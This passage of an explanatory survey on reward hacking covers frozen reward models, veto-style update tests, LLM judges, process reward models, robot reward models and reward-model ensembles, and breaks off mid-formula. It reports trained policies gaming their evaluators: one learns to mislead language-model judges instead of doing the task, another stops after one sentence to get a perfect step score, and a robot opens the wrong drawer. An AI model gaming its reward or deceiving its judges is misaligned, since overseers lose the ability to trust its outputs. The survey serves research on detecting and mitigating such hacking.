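To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each reward model. For the smallest models, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. These results rule out fast growth with more data but barely distinguish √(log M) from log M at this size. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger models. All these tests selected or reweighted responses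 from a fixed policy, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Maximising a score or using it as a veto

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring sample, and DVPO trains the policy towards higher frozen values. MCVL uses its score only to reject updates produced by ordinary training, so any one decision puts much less selection pressure on the evaluator's errors.

If a fraction q of proposed updates passes the test, a type of update that makes up a share x of the proposals can make up at most x/q of the accepted ones. For example, if 90% pass and one proposal in 1,000 exploits an error in the evaluator, at most about 1.1 in 1,000 accepted updates do. By comparison, best-of-1,000 chose the flawed response 63% of the time when it was equally rare. A veto also gives no extra advantage to an update whose value is enormously overestimated, because it treats all passing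 updates the same, whatever their margin.

KL divergence is another way to compare filtering updates with best-of-n sampling. A filter that passes a fraction q of updates shifts their distribution by log(1/q), which is about 0.1 when 90% pass. Best-of-148 sampling shifts the distribution of responses by 4, as much as a filter that passes 1.8% of updates.

The risk of exploitation also depends on which rewards the agent trains on. MCVL trains its agent on observed rewards and uses the reward model's predictions only to score proposed updates. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, an agent that goes there receives the ordinary observed reward and has no incentive to return. An agent that trains on the predictions keeps receiving the false reward and learns to seek it.

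A veto still offers limited protection over a long run. If 100 consecutive decisions each pass 90% of proposals and the same error affects all of them, the factor of 1.11 could compound to almost 38,000. MCVL's evaluator changes between comparisons, so its errors may change too, but this isn't guaranteed. Training also steers proposals towards high observed reward, so if the observed reward and the evaluator overvalue the same behaviour, training will propose that behaviour and the veto will let it through.

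### Training on a permanently frozen reward model

Opryshko and colleagues tested what happens when an agent maximises a frozen model's rewards. Their baseline started from the same pretrained networks and data as MCVL, but they froze the reward model for the rest of training. The policy and value function kept learning from that model's predicted rewards, and every transition entered the replay buffer untested.

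This agent matched the oracle, which trains on the intended reward, in five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. In the three robot tasks, the reward model had learned only from random actions. For these tasks, a small amount of data without hacking was enough to learn a reward that the agent could safely maximise, at least on average.

In Absent Supervisor, the baseline's true performance fell sharply, and nine of its ten runs ended below the worst oracle run, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. The baseline agent was following a reward model whose predictions were wrong for the environment it had entered. Its observed return was low too, so it hadn't found a way to increase that return by hacking the environment's reward.

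The baseline also did badly in Tomato Watering, where its observed return rose well above anything it could earn by watering tomatoes, while the real tomatoes dried out. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. MCVL scored policies using a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes, but the baseline couldn't use such a model because it never scored policies.

In Ant, the baseline's observed return was about 2.7 times MCVL's, and the reward model's predictions followed this inflated return instead of true performance. In the worst of the ten runs, the policy exploited the frozen model's errors until its predicted return was far higher than any policy could achieve, while its actual performance collapsed. One run had little effect on the average, so Ant still counts among the five successes despite this failure. Three baseline runs in Ant fell below the worst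 oracle run, compared with two for MCVL. In HalfCheetah, three baseline runs did so, compared with one for MCVL.

These results fit the idea that maximising a frozen evaluator is riskier than using it as a veto, but they don't isolate the effect of the veto. MCVL's reward model also kept learning from transitions that passed the test, while the baseline's did not, so some of MCVL's advantage in Absent Supervisor may come from that newer data. The researchers couldn't let the baseline's reward model learn as well, because without a test it would have learned the spurious rewards. They expect the test to matter most where a small seed dataset can't capture the intended reward.

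### Unfamiliar inputs

MCVL rejected hacking transitions less consistently in two variants of Absent Supervisor. In the first, ten supervisors could disappear after pretraining instead of one. In the second, two walls were missing. MCVL still learned the better legitimate route that the missing walls opened, so the unfamiliar layout didn't stop it from accepting useful experience.

The number of supervisors may have mattered because of how the grid worlds represent their states. The networks receive a list of zeros and ones that records what each cell contains. If an input is 1 throughout pretraining, the network never learns what a 0 there means. Each missing supervisor changes one such input, so when ten disappear, the effects of ten changes on the prediction can add up. If each change moved a predicted reward by 0.1, ten could shift it by 1, as much as the largest reward in the task.

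MCVL used the evaluator only as a veto in both variants, so low selection pressure doesn't make up for a poor comparison. The evaluator's errors don't necessarily cancel here, because a copy that has learned to cross the punishment cell visits different states from one that walks around it.

### Rewards for progress

Some errors are already in the evaluator when training begins, and they can come from data that contain no hacking. The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because its designers had rewarded it for hitting targets along the course to encourage it to finish laps quickly.

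Suppose a normal lap takes a minute, passes ten targets worth 1 each and ends with a reward of 10, for a total of 20. Circling through three targets every six seconds earns 30 per minute. A reward model trained only on normal laps correctly learns that each target gives a reward of 1, so once frozen it scores a minute of circling at 30 and a normal lap at 20.

MCVL might not even test the transitions that lead to this behaviour, because each target gives exactly the reward that the reward model predicts. Opryshko and colleagues therefore describe MCVL as a complement to better reward design. They mention potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a measure of progress. With this shaping, the boat gains reward as it moves forward and loses it on the way back, so driving in a circle earns no net reward, apart from the effect of discounting.

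Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study this problem in learned rewards in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They begin with a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that learns only from her choice may conclude that she wants vegetables, even if a healthier ice cream would suit her better.

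They define the problem as a mixture. If r is the intended reward and V is the value of a state under the best policy, a learned reward confuses the two when, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r + β V,

with β greater than 0. A state that leads to a large reward has a high V, so this formula pays the agent just for being there.

The main example has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of moving it to a stepping-stone state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the waiting state.

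Suppose the goal is worth 20 and 1% of attempts to leave succeed. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. But the stepping stone's value is about 18.6 higher than the waiting state's, because it leads straight to the goal. With β = 0.07, the learned reward for the stepping stone becomes

0.93 × (−1) + 0.07 × 18.6 = 0.37,

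taking the waiting state's value as 0. By this learned reward, staying earns 0.37 per step and the full cycle only 0.20. A policy that maximises it stays on the stepping stone for ever. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can happen for any fixed β, however small, if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

People's comparisons can produce this mixture because people look ahead when they choose. Marklund and colleagues assume a person judges a short clip of behaviour by the rewards in it plus the value of its final state. The usual method for learning rewards assumes only the rewards in the clip count. If the clips are single steps from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant. This is complete confusion (β = 1), and more data of the same kind can't correct it.

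The theorem about small β applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition exactly. There is some evidence that similar failures occur in practice. An earlier version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), describes an agent trained with a learned reward on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because it received reward for being close to success.

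Freezing such a reward model preserves the mistake, and using it to veto updates doesn't help, because the policy that stays on the ladder does score higher. Adding a correctly trained value function doesn't help either, since it would estimate future rewards from the same faulty model. MCVL is less exposed to this source of error because its reward model learns from numerical rewards rather than human choices. It has the same problem if the designers included rewards for progress in the observed reward, as in CoastRunners.

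### Language models as judges

In several experiments from 2026, researchers trained policies against frozen evaluators. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used language models to judge general response quality. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained policies to get high scores from the smaller judges.

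Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. All policies trained with judges that scored immediately ended in reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and let the gold judge's scores peak higher, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the decline.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on existing responses didn't predict what would happen in training.

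| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge (out of 100) | Policies' result under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, immediate score with a written rubric | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |

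The two 4B judges differ by less than one point in agreement but led to opposite results. The judge with the highest agreement in the table still produced reward hacking. This is consistent with Fluri and colleagues' result, since a judge's agreement on existing responses is weak evidence of how well it will score the responses that training will produce.

The apparent success in the last row was also a failure. The policies' gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one policy, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to get high scores by misleading judges instead of doing the task. The gold judge failed to detect this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target it.

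The deception also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as judge, this 8B policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, just above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Policies that started from two other models scored lower on this benchmark, so the result depends partly on the starting model. Deception that transfers between judges could also distort the over-optimisation curves, which rely on a gold model to measure the true reward. If the gold model has the same weakness as the training judge, the measured reward can keep rising after real quality has collapsed.

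### Scoring the steps of a solution

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check a policy's solutions without relying on another judge. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with such a model's score as the only reward.

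With a model from the Skywork family, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. With a model from the Qwen family, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. That policy had learned to stop after one sentence, which announced that it would solve the problem step by step.

The way each model turns its step scores into a reward helps explain these failures. The Skywork model estimates the chance of eventual success, and the reward is its score for the last step. This favoured elaborate solutions that looked like good mathematics. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and the reward is the lowest score of any step. A response with no mathematical claims gets a perfect score because it contains no mistakes.

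Tiwari and colleagues then estimated how much of the increase in Skywork reward came from style. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. When they had the trained policy's solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. That drop of 0.169 is 43% of the total gain of 0.395. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it doesn't represent much real progress either, because almost none of the answers were correct.

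An ordinary robustness test had shown little sign of this. When the researchers rephrased existing solutions, most of a larger Skywork model's scores changed by less than 0.1. Such small preferences matter more once a policy is trained to satisfy them.

The experiment is limited because the policy was small and the problems were very hard for it, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. A stronger policy might have improved at mathematics before it began changing its style.

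### Robots that act on the wrong object

In the previous experiments, an independent measure of success stayed low or fell. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which success and a harmful behaviour rose together. They trained robot policies with frozen visual reward models, which score a robot's attempt from camera images and a written instruction. The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet.

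Training with a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. It also raised the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training with the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6 points, an increase within the margin of error.

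The reward model had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot achieved very little, and these were easy to recognise. When the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. That policy scales each attempt's original probability in proportion to e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the penalty's strength. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds the average over all attempts. Here successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, both above the overall average of 0.32, so the other failures must have averaged about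 0.18.

If every attempt gets the average reward for its type and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 47%. The reward model scores success highest, but wrong-drawer failures still become more common because they mostly replace attempts with even lower scores.

With a weaker penalty, the highest scores matter more. If wrong-object attempts receive the highest scores, they eventually replace successes too, and the success rate falls as it does in the over-optimisation curves. Luo and colleagues observed this in some runs of a simpler version of the drawer task, in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sources of random noise.

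A veto based on the same scores would probably allow the drawer policy. An update that turns ten stalled attempts into five successes and five wrong-drawer openings raises the average score for those attempts from 0.18 to about 0.63. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the intended reward. The update is an improvement if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than doing nothing, but the intended return may fall if opening the wrong drawer does damage.

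Luo and colleagues also used the explanation to make a prediction before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a target cube while a similar cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the wrong cube competed directly with stacking the right one. The researchers predicted that wrong stacks would increase in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to 0% in the other two.

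The problem carried over to a physical robot. Policies trained in simulation with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the starting policy and 10.0% for policies trained on task completion. Each figure comes from 120 trials.

Luo and colleagues recommend running the starting policy before training, labelling its outcomes, and checking whether the reward model scores a harmful outcome above the attempts it would replace. This check was right in all nine of their simulation studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040. It can't detect a hack that the starting policy never performs, such as holding down Reacher's hidden button.

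They also repaired the reward without using labels. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place, rendered the images again and scored them with Robometer. The robot then got no credit for moving the wrong drawer, because the new images showed that drawer as it was at the start. The average reward for wrong-drawer failures fell to 0.19, below the average of 0.27 for all attempts. After training with this reward, the physical robot opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded about as often as with the original reward.

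## Reward-model ensembles

Luo and colleagues found the wrong-drawer error by labelling the robot's attempts, and they relied on a simulator to repair it. An ensemble can reveal some errors without labels or a simulator. Engineers train several reward models separately on the same task and combine their scores. If one model scores a bad response too high and the others don't, the combined score is less wrong than the faulty one, and engineers can use the gap between the models' scores to spot a possible error.

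### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning several scores into one:

- The *mean* is the average of the scores.
- The *worst case* is the lowest score.
- The *variance penalty* is the mean minus λ times the variance. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement costs.

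Suppose three reward models score two responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Variance | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.507 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| B | 1.4, 1.5, 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.007 | 1.3 | 1.40 |

The mean ranks A first, while the worst case and the variance penalty rank B first. The variance penalty switches from A to B at λ = 0.4.

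B is the right choice if the third model has detected a flaw in A that the other two missed. If the third model is wrong, A is worth about 2.1, and choosing B loses 0.7. The two cautious rules protect against a response that only some of the models overrate, but they can cause losses of this kind.

The cautious rules also need scores on a common scale, which reward models trained on comparisons don't automatically have. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that under the Bradley–Terry formula a model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt and still predict the same preferences. Suppose the third model adds 2 to both of its scores, so that A gets 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6, and B gets 1.4, 1.5 and 3.3. The mean still puts A ahead by 0.2. But the worst case is now 2.0 for A and 1.4 for B, and the variance penalty gives 2.24 and 1.69, so both cautious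 rules switch to A even though each model ranks the responses as before. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small training term that penalises the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and the ensemble has J members, then

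variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

average disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Disagreement here is the variance of the members' scores for one response. The shared part is absent from the second line because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the differences between them.

Take two ensembles of five models, in which every individual model has an error variance of 1.

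| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors only | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Half of the variance shared | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The models in the second ensemble disagree half as much as those in the first, but their mean has three times the error variance. Low disagreement can mean that the models are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

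In the second ensemble, the errors of any two members have a correlation ρ of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab convert this into an effective number of members,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

which is about 1.7 for these five models. Adding more models with the same correlation can never raise it above 2. In one of their audits of real reward models, an ensemble of four had an effective size of about 1.5.

This affects how much an ensemble helps when training or sampling selects for high scores. A single model whose errors had a standard deviation of 1 overrated the highest-scoring of 100 equally good responses by about 2.5. With normally distributed errors, averaging five models reduces this overestimate to 1.1 for the first ensemble but only to 1.9 for the second.

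An ensemble's scores alone are not enough to determine the error its models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that if the true quality of each response were higher by some amount h, which may differ between responses, and every model's error were lower by the same h, all the scores would stay the same. For example, if three models score a response at about 2.0, its true quality may be 2.0, or it may be 0.5 with all three models scoring it about 1.5 too high. Telling these cases apart requires either information from outside the ensemble, such as a checked answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

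Researchers can use a stronger judge to estimate how much error the ensemble members share, but the judge's own errors distort the estimate. Suppose the judge has independent errors with variance 0.3. Whenever it scores a response too low, all the members appear to have scored it too high. This raises the apparent shared variance in the second ensemble from 0.5 to 0.8. Afrin and Shihab show that using two judges with independent errors solves this problem. Researchers measure the ensemble's error against each judge and take the covariance of the two measurements, in which the judges' errors cancel on average.

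Suitable pairs of judges are hard to find. When Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, the correlation between the judges' rankings was 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Mathematics problems at least have correct answers, which can serve as one of the two measures. Even for these problems, the limit they derived on the error of a selected answer was too loose to be useful with the 80 test pairs they had. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

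### Ensembles against a gold model

The main early experiments date from 2023 and used models that are small by current standards. Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters to score pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the resulting preferences. Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so in one version of the data the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 25% of the pairs.

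The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in data order and in the random starting weights of the final layer, which outputs the score. The researchers then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against each combined score and measured the result with the gold model.

In best-of-n sampling, with reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules (the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty) beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was about 30% higher with clean labels and 70 to 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to over-optimisation, but the worst case and the variance penalty did not.

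With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). This combination didn't noticeably reduce performance. Preventing over-optimisation with a single reward model took a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was considerably worse.

Disagreement between the members during PPO helps explain why the rules gave different results. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but to only about 1.2 times under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. Training on the mean moved the policy towards responses that some members scored much higher than others.

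Larger reward models and more preference data also improved results, and an ensemble added to both gains. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four made a noticeable difference, but a fifth member added little.

This design may make ensembles look better than they are. The gold model provides both the training labels and the final scores, so any bad behaviour it scores too highly counts as good. The labels are also swapped at random, whereas human raters' mistakes can consistently favour one kind of response.

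### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used existing data, mostly human preferences, and also varied what the members had in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and which part of the text collection they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare ensembles whose five members came from different pretrained models with ensembles whose five members came from the same one.

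The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For example, the largest ones agreed with human preferences between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time. A model's top-scoring response also got higher scores from models with the same pretraining than from other models, which suggests that models with the same pretraining shared some errors.

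Different pretraining made ensembles more useful. When the largest reward models chose among candidate summaries, a bigger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy at these rates:

| Reward model making the choice | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

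In reinforcement learning, the bigger model's scores often fell while the training reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models, in many cases with ensembles whose members shared pretraining, and only at the smallest size with ensembles whose members didn't. But the bigger model had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles. When the researchers used a different language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking.

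The rule for combining scores mattered less than which reward models were in the ensemble. Taking the mean score was usually the best rule or close to it. Taking the lowest score did worse overall, although the cautious rules did slightly better in summarisation with the smaller reward models.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for hacks that ensembles failed to stop, and identified five:

- A policy trained to be a helpful assistant put about half of its answers into list form. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and this was equally true of preferred and rejected responses.
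- Summaries trained for overall quality became twice as long.
- The same summaries also copied much longer stretches of the source text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- Those summaries also left out most numbers, which are easy to get wrong.

In these cases, training on the ensemble changed the policy in the same direction as training on its individual members. The preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and training exaggerated both tendencies. The data showed no such preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training examples that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way, so their scores agree where they are least reliable.

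### Why no rule removes a shared error

Suppose the three models from the first example also score a response C, whose true quality is 0.5. All three overrate one of its features by about 1.5, and they score it 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Its mean score is 2.0, its worst-case score is 1.9, and its score after the variance penalty at λ = 0.5 is 1.997. Response C beats both A and B under every rule.

Adding an amount c to all the scores raises the mean and the lowest score by c and leaves the variance unchanged, so all three rules include the whole error in their results. A more elaborate rule might combine the scores differently, but it would still have to give C the same result as a response whose correct scores are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. This applies Afrin and Shihab's substitution to a single response.

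A larger penalty for disagreement can even make matters worse. Raising λ lowers the score of A, whose flaw only one model has detected, and hardly changes the score of C. Training then favors responses like C more strongly.

Models from different developers may share fewer errors, but they don't always. For example, the policy that learned to mislead its language-model judge also got high scores from GPT-4.1.

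### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate reward models need about five times the memory and computation of one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a survey of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, describes ensembles as the predominant method. But *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls their resource demands prohibitive when large language models generate and score responses throughout training. Some ensembles use less memory and computation by sharing most of the network between members.

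A reward model is usually a language model with a small final layer, the head, that converts the model's internal representation of a response into a score. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of the three scores. They compared this with an ensemble of three complete models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model and three training runs for each method.

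The two versions reached similar gold scores, and both avoided the decline that followed training with a single reward model. The version with shared heads needed less memory and time during PPO than the full ensemble, and one pass through the preference data instead of three. The researchers chose three members because they thought Coste and colleagues had found no gain from a fourth, but Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable gain.

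Heads on a shared network can disagree only about how to convert the same internal representation into a score. If the network represents a confident wrong answer and a correct one in almost the same way, every head will give them similar scores. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that Gleave and Irving's earlier work on summarisation found only a weak relation between this kind of disagreement and actual error, but they suspect that the choice of task explains the difference from their own results.

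A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the pretrained weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction to a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix, for instance, might be the product of a 1,000-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-1,000 matrix, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Each ensemble member has its own adapters, and all members share one stored copy of the large network.

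Ensemble members that differ only in small adapters tend to give similar scores. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that random starting weights alone did not produce a satisfactory measure of uncertainty. The researchers therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the adapters. The term joins the members' adapter matrices side by side and increases the nuclear norm of the combined matrix, which grows when its parts point in different directions. However, members with different weights can still make the same mistakes, and the added term can't supply knowledge that the shared network lacks.

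Ensembles of adapters still seem to work better than ensembles of linear heads alone. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison in which the adapters resisted reward hacking more effectively. Adapters need more computation, because each set changes the calculation inside the network, while several heads can share a single pass through it.

WARM, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models instead of their scores. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. According to *UMM-RM*, this averaging makes the model more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

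However, a single averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement for a worst-case rule or a variance penalty to use. Eisenstein and colleagues also note that work on weight averaging has covered only models that share the same pretraining. That work therefore misses the diversity in pretraining that helped most in their experiments.

| Version | What differs between members | Large networks to store | Gives a measure of disagreement |
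|---|---|---|---|
| Different pretraining | Everything but the type of data | One per member | Yes |
| Shared pretraining | Fine-tuning | One per member | Yes, but members share more errors |
| Adapters | Small corrections to some weights | One | Yes, if the members are different enough |
| Several heads | The final layer | One | Yes, for the final layer only |
| Averaged weights | Nothing after averaging | One | No |

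### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues took their three rules from earlier work on optimisation and compared them experimentally. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three follow from one formula. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper treats the reward r for a response as uncertain, with probability distribution p. In an ensemble of K members, p can give each member's score a probability of 1/K.

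Now imagine an adversary who may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution q but has to pay for the change. The cost is β times the KL divergence of q from p. The cautious reward for the response is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

minimum over q of { average of r under q + β × KL(q, p) }.

For an ensemble, q gives member i a weight q_i, and the total is

Σ q_i r_i + β Σ q_i log(K q_i).

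The weights must sum to 1. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one member to another can't change the total, so the derivative r_i + β log(K q_i) + β must be the same for every member. It follows that q_i is proportional to exp(−r_i/β), and members with low scores get more weight. Let C be the average of exp(−r_i/β) over the ensemble. The weights then satisfy

log(K q_i) = −r_i/β − log C.

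Multiplying this by β and putting it back into the total gives Σ q_i (r_i − r_i − β log C). The rewards cancel, and what remains is −β log C, or

cautious reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p.

For response A with β = 1, the average of exp(−2.0), exp(−2.2) and exp(−0.6) is 0.265, so the cautious reward is 1.33, compared with 1.40 for response B. For response A, the adversary puts 69% of the weight on the third model, which has the lowest score.

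The three rules appear when β changes:

- As β grows, any departure from p becomes too expensive, and the formula approaches the mean.
- As β shrinks towards 0, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula approaches the worst case.
- In between, the formula expands into a series that starts with the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Stopping there gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the later terms are all zero and the variance penalty is exact.

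| β | A, full formula | A, variance penalty | B, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | −0.93 | 1.37 |
| Near 0 | 0.60 | Falls without limit | 1.30 |

With β = 0.1, the variance penalty gives A a score of −0.93, although no member scored it below 0.6. The full formula can never give a score below the lowest member's. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few members provide little information about the later terms in the series. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

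For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues also suggest using the same β for the adversary as for the KL penalty in policy training, so that λ needn't be chosen separately, though they say the two needn't be equal. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues found best for best-of-n, and response A would score about −24. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely chosen λ may compensate for ensembles whose variance doesn't match their real uncertainty. They report no experiments testing this or their suggested default.

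The formula assumes an adversary, so it doesn't prove that caution is correct. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic counterpart, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument in which uncertainty raises the reward. With β = 1, it gives response A a score of 1.80, above its mean of 1.6. The reason to choose the pessimistic version is that training pushes the agent toward high scores, some of which are errors. Neither version removes errors shared by every model in the ensemble, because adding c to every score raises both results by c.

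### Later tests

In 2026, Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining the scores of five reward models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math word problems, and each rule picked one answer per problem. For 44 of the problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct.

| Rule | Correct answers chosen, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE, which tries to correct for shared influences | 11 |
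| Mean | 12 |
| Worst case | 13 |
| Variance or uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on the correlation of errors | 13 |

None of the differences from the mean is statistically significant. Across all possible groupings of the five models, the full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. The scores of the answers it selected also exceeded their true quality by less. The test covers only one task and one weak generator, and even the best rules missed most of the correct answers available.

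Singha (2026) reports a much larger effect in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The method uses an ensemble of value functions and reduces the influence of rewards where the members disagree or where human ratings vary. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that included grid worlds and simulated robots. But three simulated annotators stood in for the human raters, and the method assumes that a reward can be badly wrong only where disagreement is high. The lists and overlong summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments contradict that assumption.

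Other work, including *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), also builds ensemble disagreement into training. In direct comparisons, an ensemble usually beats an average single reward model. The cautious rules clearly helped Coste and colleagues when labels were noisy, but made little difference for Eisenstein and colleagues or for Afrin and Shihab. The strength of selection may partly explain this difference, since Coste and colleagues chose from as many as 12,500 responses, while the other two studies chose from at most 64 and 32.

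### Scoring the two branches of an update test

An ensemble could also replace the single evaluator in MCVL's update test. The method below is derived from the results above, and none of the studies described here tested it. Opryshko and colleagues score both copies of the learner with one frozen evaluator, and the ensembles in the other studies are used to choose responses or train policies.

Suppose K evaluators, each with its own reward model and value function, score the same runs of the two copies, one trained with the surprising transition and one without it. Evaluator i gives a difference

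d_i = score with the transition − score without it.

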